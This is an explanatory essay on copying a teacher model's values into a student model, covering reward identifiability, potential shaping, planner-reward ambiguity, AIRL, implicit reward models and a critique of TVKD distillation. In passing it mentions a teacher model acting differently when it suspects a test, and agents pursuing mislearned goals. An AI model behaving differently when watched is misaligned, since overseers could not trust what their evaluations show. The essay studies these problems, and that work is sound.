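Some conventions also favour a particular kind of aim. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods for inferring rewards assume that an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This treats V as constant, as if the agent cared nothing for the future. The third row of the table makes this assumption. Like B, it gives "check" a reward 1.00 higher than "skip" and gives no reward for having checked. A developer who treats log-probabilities as rewards will therefore assign the reward to the act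 of checking even if the teacher's actual reward is A.

### What Q-values, soft policies and best actions each determine

Different kinds of information about a teacher leave different amounts of its goal unknown. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compares these kinds of information by finding every change to the reward that would leave each kind the same. The paper assumes a fixed environment, unlimited data and a discount factor below 1.

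| What the developer knows | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| Q-values in every state | How an action's expected reward is divided among its possible results |
| Soft policy | The same, plus potential shaping |
| Set of optimal policies | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions best in every state |

Q-values leave the least ambiguity about a teacher's reward, but some can remain. If a command succeeds half the time, for example, a reward of 1 regardless of the outcome gives the same Q-values as a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure, because the expected reward is the same. This ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the state and action, and it doesn't arise in plain text, where each token has only one possible result. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for text, rewards and optimal Q-values correspond one to one. So if a model's logits were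 its Q-values, including their offsets, they would determine its reward.

Observing a soft policy leaves potential shaping as a further unknown, in agreement with Cao and colleagues' theorem. Knowing only which actions are best leaves much more unknown. An agent that always picks the best action will check every time, whether the reward for checking is 0.01 or 1,000. A soft agent would check 50.2% of the time for 0.01 and almost always for 1,000, so how often it fails to check reveals how strongly it prefers checking. If a developer collects text by always taking the teacher's most probable token, this information is lost. Training on the full probabilities preserves it, although the developer still needs to know β to convert probabilities into rewards.

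Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything one can compute from an object is at least as ambiguous as the object. One can compute both a soft policy and the set of optimal actions from Q-values, but cannot recover the true V from a soft policy's probabilities. A method that returns a single reward from behaviour alone therefore needs an additional assumption to select it, such as a preference for small rewards.

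Whether this matters depends on how the developer will use the reward. If the developer wants to compute the best policy for the same environment, any reward in the class will do, but then the developer could also have copied the teacher's policy directly. So in a fixed environment, knowing V exactly does not help a student predict what the teacher would do any better than knowing the policy exactly.

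Other data could fill the gap. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between fragments of behaviour, including single steps, would determine the reward for every possible step. The noise has to follow a known pattern in which errors are more common when the fragments are closer in reward, because the error rate then reveals the size of the difference. A developer might try asking a teacher to compare unfinished conversations, but the answers would be more text from the same model, and the reward they imply might not be the one that guides its actions.

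Deadlines could also help. An agent with one step left has no later steps to consider, so its choices reveal its immediate rewards, and comparing them with its earlier choices helps to reveal V. Cao and colleagues prove that this can determine a reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the final values are known and the actions have varied enough effects. But the agent must also be able to occupy any of the states at the same step. Text generation fails this condition because a prefix with 40 generated tokens can occur only at step 40.

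### A single response to a single prompt

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually gives a reward only for the complete response. If the reference model is also known, most of the ambiguity disappears. Rafailov and colleagues show that for text with γ equal to 1,

β ln(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Before the last token, r is zero, so each token's log-ratio, multiplied by β, equals the change in V that it causes. Adding these up from the start of the response gives V at every later point, relative to V at the prompt. At the last token the reward arrives and V falls to zero, which gives

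total reward = V(prompt) + β × sum of all the log-ratios

Suppose β is 1 and a three-token response has log-ratios of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.9. V is 0.4 above its starting value after one token and 0.3 above after two, and the reward for the full response is 1.2 above that starting value. The developer can compute these differences without training a value function.

It works because the assumption rules out rewards on intermediate tokens, which potential shaping would generally add. The only exception is a potential that stays constant throughout the response, which changes the reward of every response to that prompt by the same amount. So the policy determines V up to one constant per prompt. Conversely, the changes in V determine the log-ratios and, together with the reference model, the policy.

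In this setting, the teacher's probabilities already contain everything a student could learn from V about the teacher's preferences between responses. Copying V may still affect how well training works, as it did in the Atari experiments of Rusu and colleagues. The equivalence depends on the teacher being optimal. A separately trained value function, or one computed from logits with arbitrary offsets, may not match the log-ratios at all.

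The missing constant, V(prompt), equals the β ln Z(x) term from the derivation of the log-ratio. It cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the loss used by Kwon and colleagues leaves it out.

The teacher's behaviour doesn't reveal how rewards compare across prompts, because V can differ between them. Suppose the teacher's response to "clean the folder" has a reward 1.2 above V at that prompt, and its response to "recover my deleted files" has a reward only 0.3 above V at its own. The first response has the higher reward if V is the same at both prompts, but not if V is 2 higher at the second. A developer would need to know V at each prompt to tell whether tidying files or recovering them ranks higher under the teacher's goal, or how many untidy folders are as bad as one lost file.

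It isn't clear that a teacher trained only on separate prompts meaningfully represents how good one situation is compared with another. Adding 5 to the reward for every response to one prompt would leave the ideal policy unchanged, so the teacher's behaviour doesn't have to reflect such comparisons. If the student later has to make them, it will need another source for them.

Multi-turn conversations bring back some of the ambiguity, because the user's reply changes V and the model has no log-ratio for it. Suppose the agent asks for permission to delete files, and the user says yes half the time, however the agent asks. Adding 1 to every final reward that follows a yes and subtracting 1 from every final reward that follows a no changes neither the expected value of asking nor the differences between the agent's options after each reply. A teacher that prefers to get permission could therefore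 behave exactly like one that prefers to be turned down. If some wordings made a yes more likely, the teacher's choice of wording would start to reveal which it preferred. Tool outputs create the same problem whenever a command can return more than one result.

### Teachers that may be irrational

Everything so far assumes that the teacher pursues its reward well, apart from the randomness of a soft policy. But language models also make systematic mistakes. A teacher might delete a file because deleting it serves the teacher's goal, or because the teacher mispredicts what the command does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows how much depends on this assumption. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its mathematics applies to any policy.

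They divide an agent into a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

For any planner p, they define an opposite planner, −p, which treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Giving −R to −p therefore produces the same policy, p(R), as giving R to p. Suppose the coding agent always asks before deleting files. This behaviour fits a reward for keeping files safe and a planner that is good at earning it, but it fits equally well with a reward for destroying files and a planner that always gets as little reward as possible. It also fits a planner that ignores the reward and always produces this policy, in which case the reward could be anything, including zero.

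With an indifferent planner, every reward fits every policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward, so the ambiguity is far worse than that from potential shaping. If the agent is known to be rational, observing it in a second, suitably different environment would determine the reward up to a constant. Without that assumption, observing more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the opposite planner-reward pair makes the same predictions as the true one in every environment.

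When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes only a few symbols, so the opposite pair is about as simple as the true one, just as "minimise destruction" is about as short as "maximise safety".

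The indifferent planner is also about as simple as any explanation can be. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that explains the policy produces that policy, so the policy takes little more code to describe than the simplest such pair. An indifferent planner with zero reward takes only a few more symbols to describe than the policy itself. The same is true of a pair in which the reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. These results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language that gives any chosen pair a very short name.

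Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair a person would consider reasonable is much more complex than these, because it would have to specify each of the agent's biases in detail. For people, that would include why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the conjecture informally but don't prove it.

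The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A complicated planner-reward pair could still be the simplest description of an agent's behaviour if the agent works by applying that planner to that reward. A program for the indifferent planner would then have to contain the true pair, or something equally long, to produce the right policy. But even if the conjecture is false, the true pair would be only slightly simpler than the indifferent one, and simplicity still couldn't reliably distinguish the true pair from its opposite.

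Looking inside an agent may help reveal its goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls, matching his bet. She might want to win money and think, based on her cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning is different. If Alice were a program, the first version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above one half. The second would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it was below one half.

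A developer with a teacher's weights can examine its reasoning in a way that nobody can examine Alice's. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. A language model's internal quantities have no names, so the developer would first have to work out which of them represents a chance of winning.

### Normative assumptions

People routinely judge what others want, and often agree, so they must be using something besides observation and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call this normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These beliefs can't be deduced from observations alone. Armstrong's later post *Learning human preferences* (2020) gives examples such as "people are at least weakly rational".

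Nobody knows how many assumptions an observer would need. Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for an algorithm to interpret the rest of what people have written about them. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to be enough. The algorithm would learn categories that fit the examples but misclassify new cases. Making it more intelligent wouldn't help, because the categories would be poorly defined.

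Developers of AI teachers are in a better position than people who study human preferences, because they know which reward the teacher received in training and can put it in as many situations as they like. It seems reasonable to assume that training produced a planner that works towards rewards rather than against them, and that an agent which handles files correctly in thousands of tasks understands the delete command. These assumptions make it very implausible that the teacher values destruction but plans against its own rewards. They don't establish that it learned the intended reward, since the agent in CoinRun was competent and still ran past the coin.

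### Intent as a set of dispositions

One could respond that there is no further fact about which pair is the true one. On this view, an agent's intent is just its dispositions, meaning what it would do in every possible situation, including those where someone else guarantees the outcome, takes away the usual means or gives the agent new information. A competent protector of files and a hopelessly incompetent destroyer of files would act identically in all of these situations, so a student that copied those dispositions would have missed nothing. Ward and colleagues' test of intent fits this view well because it depends only on how behaviour changes.

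This is convincing if the student copies the whole policy, because it would then be as safe as its teacher, whichever planner and reward one used to describe them. But copying values means separating the reward from the planner and giving it to a student with its own planner. A competent student given the opposite reward would destroy the files, and one given a reward of zero would have no reason to ask before deleting them. The developer therefore has to choose a planner and reward pair, even if the pair is only a convenient description. The choice matters most if the student is meant to improve on the teacher, because the developer then has to decide which parts of the teacher's behaviour are mistakes.

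The view also doesn't solve the problem of potential shaping. An agent with reward A and one with reward B check equally often in the original environment, but only the second would still favour checking if the check no longer led to Checked. Their dispositions differ, so their intents do too. A developer who has seen a teacher in only one environment can't tell which intent a student will inherit.

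## Do copied values still guide well when the situation changes?

Developers often use students in conditions that their teachers never faced. For example, an update may break a command, or a better tool may become available. Copied values can help a student adapt, but how much depends on which values it copied and where in the task the change occurs.

### Two changes to the checking example

Suppose the teacher has reward A, which gives 1 for finishing the job with the user's files checked. In the first change, an update breaks the checking command. The command still reports success but no longer examines anything, so "check" now leads to Unchecked. The change also adds an action, "phone", which means asking the user to look at the files and leads to Checked. As before, β and γ are both 1.

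A student that copied the teacher's probabilities has no probability for "phone", so it still checks with a probability of 0.731. A student that copied the Q-values does the same, because it has only the old values of 1 for "check" and 0 for "skip".

A student that copied reward B, stored as a number for each state and action, can plan with the new transitions, but it gets a reward of 1 for checking even if the check achieves nothing. If the developer sets the reward for the unseen action, "phone", to 0, the student checks with a probability of e/(e + 2), or 0.576. Zero isn't always neutral, though. If the developer had stored the teacher's log-probabilities as rewards, "check" would have −0.31 and "skip" −1.31, so "phone" would look like the best option, with a probability of 0.5, only because nobody had scored it.

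A student that copied the teacher's V assigns a value of 1 to Checked and 0 to Unchecked. If it also has a correct model of where each action now leads, it phones with probability 0.576, as does a student that plans with reward A.

Copying V works here because reward A is zero for the first move. With reward B, V is 0 in both Checked and Unchecked, so a student that copied only V would choose each of the three actions a third of the time, while a teacher with reward B would still favour checking. In general, a student has to combine V with the reward for the step.

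In the second change, the checking command works again and "phone" is gone, but a background program now overwrites the files after every check. Checked now leads to End only through Unchecked, so a student that plans with reward A values checking and not checking equally and checks half the time. The student that copied V still assigns Checked a value of 1, so it checks with a probability of 0.731.

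| What the student copied | Check is broken, phone is available | Check is undone later |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities or Q-values | Checks, 0.731 | Checks, 0.731 |
| Reward B, by state and action | Checks, 0.576 | Checks, 0.731 |
| V | Phones, 0.576 | Checks, 0.731 |
| Reward A | Phones, 0.576 | Indifferent, 0.5 |

V is a forecast of everything that follows a state. A student that has V can work out what its next action will do, but it relies on the teacher's old forecast for everything after that. So V can still guide the student well if the next step changes, but not if a later one does. Even in the first case, V(Start) is out of date, because the extra option raises the correct value from 1.31 to ln(e + 2), or 1.55. The error doesn't affect the choice at Start, but it would mislead a student deciding whether to take on the job. In tasks where the agent keeps returning to the same states,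 changing a single action can make V wrong almost everywhere.

Changes like these can happen when a model uses tools or talks to people, but not in plain text generation. For instance, a command may start to do something different, or users may start to reply differently.

### Repairing old Q-values

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, show how to update old Q-values when the transitions change but the reward for each state and action doesn't. The new Q is the old Q plus a correction. To find the correction, one solves another reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward for each step is

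γ × (expected V(s′) under the new transitions − expected V(s′) under the old ones)

Suppose "check" now leads to Unchecked and there is no "phone". The reward for "check" in the correction problem is 0 − 1 = −1, and nothing later has changed, so Q for "check" falls from 1 to 0. The student becomes indifferent, which is correct. In a longer task, the student would also have to learn corrections for later steps, which may take much of the work of solving the task again.

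If the student keeps its old Q-values, its behaviour is optimal for a different reward, which is the original one minus the expression above. In the example, the reward for "check" becomes 0 − (−1) = 1, the same as in reward B. So if a student copies Q-values from a teacher rewarded for checked files, and the command then breaks, the student will act like an agent rewarded just for running the command.

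### What the reward is attached to

Under the original transitions, rewards A and B differ only by potential shaping, which never changes the best policy. They lead to different behaviour after the first change because reward B, as stored above, is not a shaped version of A under the new transitions.

The potential that turns A into B is 1 at Checked and 0 elsewhere, so it adds 1 for entering Checked and subtracts 1 for leaving it. In the original environment, the only way to enter Checked was to choose "check", so one could record the bonus for entering as a reward for that action. After the update, a reward recorded this way gives the bonus for a check that doesn't lead to Checked.

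If the developer instead stores the bonus as a function of the next state, the student gets 1 for phoning, because phoning takes it to Checked. It then loses 1 for leaving Checked and gets 1 from reward A for reaching End, so it phones with a probability of 0.576. In the second change, it gets 1 for entering Checked, loses 1 for leaving and gets nothing at End, so it is indifferent. Both results match those for reward A because the bonuses cancel along whatever path the student takes, so the match doesn't depend on the transitions.

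Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general problem. When a reward is stored by state and action, its shaping term is γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential and T(s, a) is the state the action led to in training. If the action later leads somewhere else, the term still contains the potential of the old destination. They recommend inferring a reward that depends only on the current state, so that no action is rewarded for its own sake.

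They prove that this works under two conditions. The true reward must also depend only on the state, and every state must be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The difference between the inferred and true rewards can't depend on the action, so any leftover potential must be equal at all the states that can follow a given state. When all states are linked, the potential is therefore the same everywhere, and the inferred reward is correct up to a constant.

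Text generation fails the second condition, because each prefix can be reached from only one previous prefix. Restricting the reward to states would achieve little anyway, because a prefix contains every token chosen so far. A reward for writing "Ask" can always be rewritten as a reward for being in a state whose last token is "Ask".

Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward which works under all transitions must depend only on the state. This claim is too strong, because shaping stored by current and next state depends on both states and still preserves the best policy under any transitions. Their proof uses an example in which the shaping is instead stored by state and action.

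Some aims also can't be expressed as a reward for single states. Reward A, for example, depends on two states in sequence, Checked and then End. A student whose reward is 1 for being in Checked would phone after the first change, as it should, but after the second change it would keep running checks that the background program undoes. The developer could fix this by adding whether the files were still checked at the end to the description of the state, but would have to know that the distinction mattered.

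### Robots in altered environments

Fu and colleagues tested their method, AIRL, on simulated agents. AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's. The classifier's score has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), so g can learn the reward while h learns any shaping. The developer then keeps g and discards h. If the two conditions above hold and each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, g equals the true reward and h equals V, each up to a constant.

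*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (AIRL) tests whether learned rewards still work when the environment changes. In one test, rewards were learned from an expert in a small random environment with 16 states, and then all the transitions between states were changed. A reward that depended only on the state led to optimal behaviour in the new environment, while one that depended on both state and action did only slightly better than acting at random. In another test, an agent had to go around the left side of a wall during training and around the right side afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The methods with state-action rewards encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked.

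The hardest test used a four-legged robot trained to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy copied from the expert had been nearly optimal with four working legs, but it now scored −58.8 and didn't move forward. A policy retrained with AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, and the robot learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs.

This is good evidence that a copied goal can be useful when the copied behaviour no longer works. But retraining with the true reward scored 315.5, so the copied reward was far from perfect. A state-only reward is also not enough by itself, since another method that used one scored −43.4. The comparison also favoured the copied reward, because the robot could practise with it in its new body, while the copied policy had to work without further training. A student language model that is deployed as soon as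 it receives a teacher's values may not get that chance to practise.

### Changed probabilities and changed discounting

Allowing rewards to depend on the next state avoids the problem with shaping but creates another. If the earlier command, which succeeds half the time, has an expected reward of 1, then a reward of 1 for either result would fit the teacher's Q-values, but so would −12.75 for success and 14.75 for failure. If an update raises the success rate to 90%, the expected reward stays at 1 with the first set of rewards but falls to −10 with the second.

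Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities change, then for any expected value one chooses, some reward fits the teacher's old Q-values perfectly and has that expected value in the new environment. This is possible because a reward can always have one chosen average under the old probabilities and another under the new ones, as long as the two sets of probabilities differ. The same is true if the developer knows only the teacher's policy.

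The theorem describes which rewards are consistent with the data, and a learning algorithm biased toward small or simple rewards wouldn't produce −12.75 and 14.75. But then that bias, rather than anything in the teacher's behaviour, determines what the student does in the new environment.

Limiting the reward to the state and action removes this freedom, but shaping from the old transitions then becomes a fixed part of the reward. The developer therefore has to choose between a reward stored by state and action, which may reward the teacher's old methods, and one that can depend on the next state, which may have almost any value for results the teacher rarely or never produced.

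Storing the reward by next state doesn't protect it from a change in the discount factor. If the old factor is γ and the new one is γ′, the shaping bonus can be rewritten as

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is valid shaping for the new discount factor, so it doesn't change the optimal policy. The remainder is a real reward for entering s′, and it can be large because Φ is arbitrary.

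For example, one reward that fits the teacher's original behaviour gives −4 for checking and 5 for finishing from Checked. Without discounting, these add up to 1, as they do for reward A. If the student's discount factor is 0.5, checking is worth −4 + 0.5 × 5 = −1.5, and the student checks 18% of the time. With reward A, checking is worth 0.5 and the student checks 62% of the time.

A developer can also cause this error by assuming the wrong kind of discounting for the teacher. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that most methods for inferring rewards assume exponential discounting, with a constant γ, although behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically.

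### Observing the teacher in several environments

The best remedy is to observe the teacher in more than one environment. Suppose a developer swaps the two actions' results, so that "check" leads to Unchecked and "skip" leads to Checked. The log-odds of checking, meaning ln(probability of "check" / probability of "skip"), are then

original: [r(check) + V(Checked)] − [r(skip) + V(Unchecked)]

swapped: [r(check) + V(Unchecked)] − [r(skip) + V(Checked)]

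The difference in immediate reward between checking and skipping is half the sum of the original and swapped log-odds. Half their difference, original minus swapped, is how much more Checked is worth than Unchecked. A teacher with reward A has log-odds of 1 originally and −1 after the swap, so the immediate rewards are equal and Checked is worth 1 more than Unchecked. A teacher with reward B has log-odds of 1 both times, so the immediate reward is 1 higher for checking than for skipping, and Checked and Unchecked are worth the same.

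Cao and colleagues prove a general version for soft policies and rewards that depend on the state and action. If the teacher has the same reward in two environments that differ enough in their transitions or discount factors, its two policies determine the reward up to a constant. Each state-action pair gives one equation, and the unknowns are each state's value in the two environments. There are usually more equations than unknowns, but some equations may be redundant, so the environments must differ enough.

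Environments that differ only slightly may be enough to identify the reward in theory but useless in practice. Suppose "check" in the second environment still leads to Checked 99% of the time and to Unchecked otherwise. The log-odds fall from 1 to 0.99 under reward A and stay at 1 under reward B, so an error of 0.01 in measuring the teacher's log-odds could make the developer infer the wrong reward. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity to estimation error.

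In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test for whether two environments are different enough to identify the reward. They calculate the rank of the matrix of the equations' coefficients, which is the number of independent equations. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. In 100 random cases with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. On a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward both when the experts had two different levels of random movement and when only the discount factor differed.

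Some rewards can't be inferred from an agent's behaviour, however many environments it is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, an agent that can't affect the weather behaves the same way whether or not it likes rain. For a coding agent, that part of the state might be whether another team's server is running. Not knowing whether the teacher wants the server running is harmless as long as no agent can affect it, but could matter a great deal if the student later gets permission to shut it down.

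Developers often don't need to identify the reward completely, though. Rolland and colleagues also show that every reward that fits the teacher in two environments leads to optimal behaviour in a particular third one exactly when observing an expert there would provide no further information about the reward. They tested this on a grid with wind that the agent couldn't control. After observing four experts, each under a different distribution of wind directions, they still couldn't identify the reward, but a reward that fitted all four produced an optimal policy under a new distribution.

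Knowing what the reward could depend on also helps. In a model of a company deciding how much to invest, the reward could not be identified in general because the company could not control random changes in its productivity. But when Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), two environments were enough to find the weights exactly. A developer with a reliable list of what a teacher model's reward might depend on could perhaps do something similar.

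### Querying a language model in varied settings

For a coding agent, a developer could set up several versions of the same job in a sandbox. In one, the checking command is broken but another tool works, and in another, something undoes the check before the job ends. The developer would record the probability the teacher gives each option. If the teacher switches to whatever gets the files checked, and becomes less likely to check when checking no longer helps, it probably values the checked files. This resembles Ward and colleagues' test of intent, but also measures how strong the preference is.

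The method assumes that the teacher understands what has changed. A teacher that doesn't realise the command is broken will keep using it, and the equations will then wrongly assign reward B to the teacher. The developer can describe the change in the prompt and ask the teacher to predict the result of each action, but a correct prediction doesn't guarantee that the teacher uses it when choosing. The teacher must also have the same aims in every version of the situation, and its aims may differ if it suspects that some versions are tests.

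Nobody could apply the rank test to every possible conversation, because there are too many states. A more realistic goal is to keep adding settings until new ones stop changing the inferred reward, at least for the kinds of task the student will do. This is an informal version of the result about a third environment, without its guarantee.

A simpler way to use the same queries is to train the student directly on the teacher's choices in these settings. The student would then learn to phone when the command is broken, and nobody would need to infer a reward. Inferring values is worth the extra trouble only if the student will face situations the developer didn't think to include and can plan well enough to act on the values there.

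### When the wording changes

So far, each reward has been a table with the right entry for every familiar state. A language model has to generalise from examples, and it can get the reward wrong even when only the wording changes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* investigates this by comparing two ways of getting a reward from a language model. The implicit reward comes from the log-ratio with the reference model. The explicit reward comes from a small added output layer that converts the model's internal representation of the whole response into a single number. Both versions start from the same language model and train on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses with the same loss.

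In the clearest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained the models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. The researchers then paraphrased the responses. The explicit rewards still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The implicit rewards were almost always higher for paraphrased disagreement than for paraphrased agreement.

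The explanation is that when training makes one way of agreeing more likely, it takes probability away from other words that could have appeared in the same place, which often mean the same thing. Likewise, making one form of disagreement less likely makes its alternatives more likely. The explicit reward instead depends on the internal representation, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings, so training on one response carries over to its paraphrases.

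The paper proves an extreme version of this for one-token responses, assuming that training changes only the output layer. The difference in implicit reward between two tokens then depends only on those tokens' output weights. Training on other tokens doesn't change these weights, so the model never learns to prefer either of two tokens that were absent from the training data. An explicit reward can still rank them correctly if their representations are informative enough.

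The paper also rules out a common alternative explanation, that implicit rewards are worse because the model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The researchers trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, even though the model behind it couldn't produce any correct routes.

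The results on more realistic data were less one-sided. The researchers trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on either general chat data or mathematics. The table shows the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly. For the chat-trained models, "new wording" means paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and "new subject" means mathematics and code. For the mathematics-trained models, "new wording" means a different set of mathematics problems, and "new subject" means chat and code.

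| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | New subject | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar examples | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | New subject | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit rewards did worse when the wording changed, but after training on chat they did much better than explicit rewards on new subjects. The paper doesn't explain this advantage. After training on mathematics, neither kind did much better than guessing on new subjects.

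Sensitivity to wording is a particular problem when copying values from log-probabilities, since a student will often express the same decision in different words from its teacher. A developer with the teacher's weights and some preference data could train an explicit reward instead, and the results suggest that paraphrasing would affect it less. But these tests measured only whether a reward model picked the better of two written responses. They didn't change the consequences of any action, so a reward that handles every paraphrase of "I'll run the check first" might still give running the check a high score after the command has stopped working.

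## What happened when teachers' values were transferred in practice?

In the earliest comparison, the Atari experiments of Rusu and colleagues, students that copied their teachers' Q-values did worst, because a squared-error loss gives little weight to small differences in value between actions.

The Q-values contained useful information, since students that matched probabilities computed from them did better. Rusu and colleagues divided the Q-values by 0.01 before applying softmax, which magnified the small gaps. If the two best actions have Q-values of 1.00 and 0.98, softmax alone gives them probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, but dividing by 0.01 first gives 0.88 and 0.12. A student that ranks the two actions in the wrong order then has a large loss, whereas its squared error on the Q-values would be tiny.

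Most later methods for language models use the teacher's values to adjust another training signal, such as a set of preferences or a score on the student's own text, rather than training the student to reproduce Q or V. Students usually improve, but it isn't immediately clear how much of the improvement comes from the values.

### Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation

Kwon and colleagues call their method Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation, or TVKD. It uses pairs of better and worse responses, and has five steps:

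1. Train a large teacher on the pairs by direct preference optimisation.
2. Run the teacher over both responses in each pair and save its logits.
3. Treat the logits as Q-values, and compute the teacher's V before and after each token as their smoothed maximum.
4. Subtract to find how much each token changed V.
5. Train a smaller student on the same pairs with the loss below.

loss = −ln σ(G − α × D)

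Here σ is the logistic function. G, the student's lead, is β times the gap in log-probability between the better response and the worse one. (One version measures both log-probabilities relative to a reference model.) D is the sum of the changes in the teacher's V over the better response, minus the same sum over the worse response. α sets the strength of the teacher's influence, and setting it to zero gives ordinary preference training.

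This loss doesn't compare the student's V with the teacher's. For every pair, the gradient raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, as it would without a teacher. The teacher's values change only the strength of this update, which is proportional to σ(αD − G). If G is 1, this factor is 0.27 without a teacher, 0.46 when αD is 0.84, and 0.14 when αD is −0.84.

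Kwon and colleagues tested TVKD with an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for which another language model grades the answers out of 10, the student scored 3.97, compared with 3.70 after ordinary preference training. The teacher scored 5.74, so using its values closed about 13% of the gap. With two methods that matched the teacher's probabilities, the student scored 3.46 and 3.55, slightly below its 3.56 before any preference training.

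A second preference dataset gave a similar gain, from 3.77 to 3.98. With other pairs of models the gains were smaller, ranging from 0.01 for a student with 500 million parameters to 0.11 for one with 3 billion. The results tables give no margins of error, and a gain of 0.01 could easily be noise.

### Only the last value counts

When the changes in V are summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel, as they do with shaping bonuses. This leaves V(s_T) − V(s₀), where s_T is the end of the response.

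The starting state s₀ is the prompt, which is the same for both responses, so V(s₀) cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other. That leaves

D = V(end of better response) − V(end of worse response)

Suppose the teacher's V develops as follows over two responses of three tokens each.

| | Prompt | After token 1 | After token 2 | After token 3 | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
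| Worse response | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

D is 1.0 − (−0.2) = 1.2, which is also 3.0 − 1.8. With α at 0.7, the setting that worked best for Kwon and colleagues, αD is the 0.84 used above. Although TVKD calculates a value for every token, the student receives only one number per pair, and the values after tokens 1 and 2 don't affect it. If V after token 1 of the better response were 100 instead of 2.4, the loss would be the same.

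Setting the teacher's V to zero at the end of each response makes both sums −2.0 and D zero. The loss is then the same as in ordinary preference training, whatever the teacher's values were earlier in the responses.

Kwon and colleagues present their term as potential shaping, which can't change which policy is best. A true shaping term can't transfer the teacher's preferences, because a perfectly trained student would have the same policy with or without it. Shaping can still speed up learning when an agent gets feedback at each step, but the TVKD loss uses only the total for each response, so a true shaping term wouldn't speed up learning here either.

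The paper's appendix shows how the term remains. The main derivation sets V to zero at the end of a response for the student's own task but not for the teacher, so the teacher's V stays in the loss. A second derivation, which includes the reference model, has a separate formula for the last step but then adds up the changes as if every step were alike, which leaves the same term. The proof that the best policy doesn't change also arrives at V(s_T) − V(s₀), which the paper dismisses because it depends only on the first and last states and not on the actions. But in text generation the last state is the whole response, so this difference depends on every action.

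TVKD therefore adds a real reward to each response, equal to α times the teacher's V at the end. An ideal student would choose responses with probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) + αV(s_T)) / β)

So the method can transfer something from the teacher, but only because the added term isn't true shaping. The quantity it transfers, V at the end of a response, is odd. It is a smoothed maximum of the teacher's logits for the token that would follow the response. Ordinary training on single responses provides no correct token at that point. The logits also have the arbitrary offset described earlier, which can differ between the two endings.

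### Did the teacher's preferences cause the gain?

One of the paper's own measurements makes this doubtful. Kwon and colleagues found that the summed changes in the teacher's V were higher for the better response 25.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, but they count the result as a success because summed log-probabilities reached only 19.6%. Taken at face value, the teacher's values favoured the worse response in about three out of four pairs, so they usually weakened the push towards the better one.

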